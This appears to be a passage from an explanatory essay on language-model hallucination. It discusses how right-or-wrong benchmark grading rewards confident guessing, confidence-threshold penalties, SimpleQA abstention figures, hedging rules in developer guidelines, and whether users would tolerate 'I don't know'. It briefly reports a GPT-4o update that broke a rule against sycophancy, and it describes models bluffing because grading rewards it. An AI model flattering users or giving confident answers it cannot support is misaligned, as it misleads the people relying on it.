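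"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Language models also grade several of the other nine, and may occasionally mark a confident bluff as correct.

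Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model in advance how many. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25$, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives it as 2, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

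| Chance of being right | Average score under right-or-wrong grading | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | -1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With the penalty, a model that is only 50% sure does better to abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score, and above that the model should answer. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold because no single model can do best under every hidden penalty. A cautious model would score higher if the penalty were harsh, and a bold one if it were mild. A model that knows the threshold can adapt to it.

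OpenAI's article announcing the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5 thinking mini, but it made almost three times as many errors. The two models tie when each wrong answer loses about 0.04 points, so GPT-5 thinking mini scores higher if an error does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. With $t = 0.5$, where an error loses a full point, GPT-5 thinking mini scores -4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores -51. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and beaten both. GPT-5 thinking mini still answered many questions on which its confidence should have been below 50%.

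The comparison shows that accuracy scores can hide large differences between models, but these models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so it doesn't prove that grading caused the difference. Kalai and colleagues also base their case about benchmarks on incentives rather than an experiment. Damani and colleagues' training results support that case, since their model was badly overconfident after training that rewarded only correctness.

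The proposal would also do less for hedging than for abstention. A grader looking for the right date should mark "It was 1879" and "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1879" the same, with or without the penalty, so the model gains nothing by adding the hedge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedges, omitted details and clarifying questions. To reward confidence-matched style, a benchmark would have to score how sure an answer sounds as well as whether it is right.

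Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because a model that does well on an honesty test can still lose on the leaderboards developers care about. But changing how benchmarks score errors wouldn't change how users vote. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer, so a model judged on those ratings would score higher by answering, however unsure it was.

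### What developers tell their models to do

Developers ask for something close to confidence-matched style in their published rules. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking agrees with the order that Fein and colleagues wanted from reward models.

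A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on the differences in points between them. Suppose a plain right answer earns 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a plain wrong answer 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a plain answer averages $4p$ points, a hedged one $1 + 2p$ and no answer 2. The model should then answer plainly above 50% confidence and abstain below it, and hedging is never better than both. If a hedged right answer earns 3.5 points instead of 3, hedging becomes the best choice between 40% and 67%. So a developer who follows the ranking but gives hedged right answers too few points would train a model to either answer plainly or abstain, and never to hedge.

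Under later versions of the Model Spec, the assistant should express doubt when that doubt would, or should, affect what the user does, and take more care when the stakes are high. By that standard, it is more important to hedge an uncertain drug dose than an uncertain date in a pub quiz.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It lists needless caveats among the faults of excessive caution. It also discourages deliberate vagueness, so the model shouldn't avoid both errors and hedges by making claims too broad to check, though it may openly decline to answer.

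Neither document shows how often the models comply. The GPT-4o update broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, and OpenAI released it anyway because no launch test covered that rule. For the same reason, a rule about hedging needs its own test that counts missing and needless hedges separately.

### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, responded to Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy in an essay for The Conversation. As Tangermann reported in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing argued that AI companies have little economic reason to adopt it. He said that users are used to confident answers to almost anything, and that many would soon leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. He also argued that measuring uncertainty would cost more, because a system has to consider several possible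 answers and estimate its confidence in each, across millions of queries a day.

The experiment on refusals gives the first part some support. If 30% of answers became bare refusals and people rated them as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, average satisfaction would fall by roughly half a point out of five, even if every refusal replaced a wrong answer. This estimate extrapolates beyond the study, in which at most 22% of answers were refusals. It also covers only immediate satisfaction, and nobody has shown how large a drop would make people switch to another assistant.

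The 30% is also an assumption about how often an assistant would need to abstain. GPT-5 thinking mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA, but that benchmark consists of difficult factual questions. Much of what people ask an assistant to do, such as rewriting an email, doesn't call for a factual answer. An assistant that can search the web can look up many of the facts it is unsure of. Kalai and colleagues point out that search sometimes fails to settle a question, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing in those cases.

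Hedging is a more direct reply to Xing, whose argument is about an assistant that doesn't answer. In Pasch's data, technical disclaimers lost far fewer votes than technical refusals. In the medical experiment, impersonal hedges on half of the answers didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to depend on the AI, although "I'm not sure" did. A company worried about losing customers could therefore have its assistant keep giving its best guess and say when it is guessing.

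The objection about extra computation is strongest for methods that sample many answers to each question. Training can avoid most of that computation. On short factual questions, Damani and colleagues' model needed only about a fifth more text to state its confidence, and the added text would matter less in a long answer.

Xing's point about competition is harder to answer. If one company's assistant admits doubt and its rivals' assistants don't, some users may pick a rival before they discover how often it is wrong. Changing shared benchmarks would help with the pressure from leaderboards, since every developer would face the same penalty for confident errors. It would help less with users who judge an assistant by a few answers they never check. Customers who are harmed by errors, such as a law firm that files a false citation, have more reason to check answers and to prefer an assistant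 that warns them when it is unsure. A company could set a higher confidence threshold for answering these customers than for answering trivia questions, which is easier when the threshold is an explicit instruction, as Kalai and colleagues propose.
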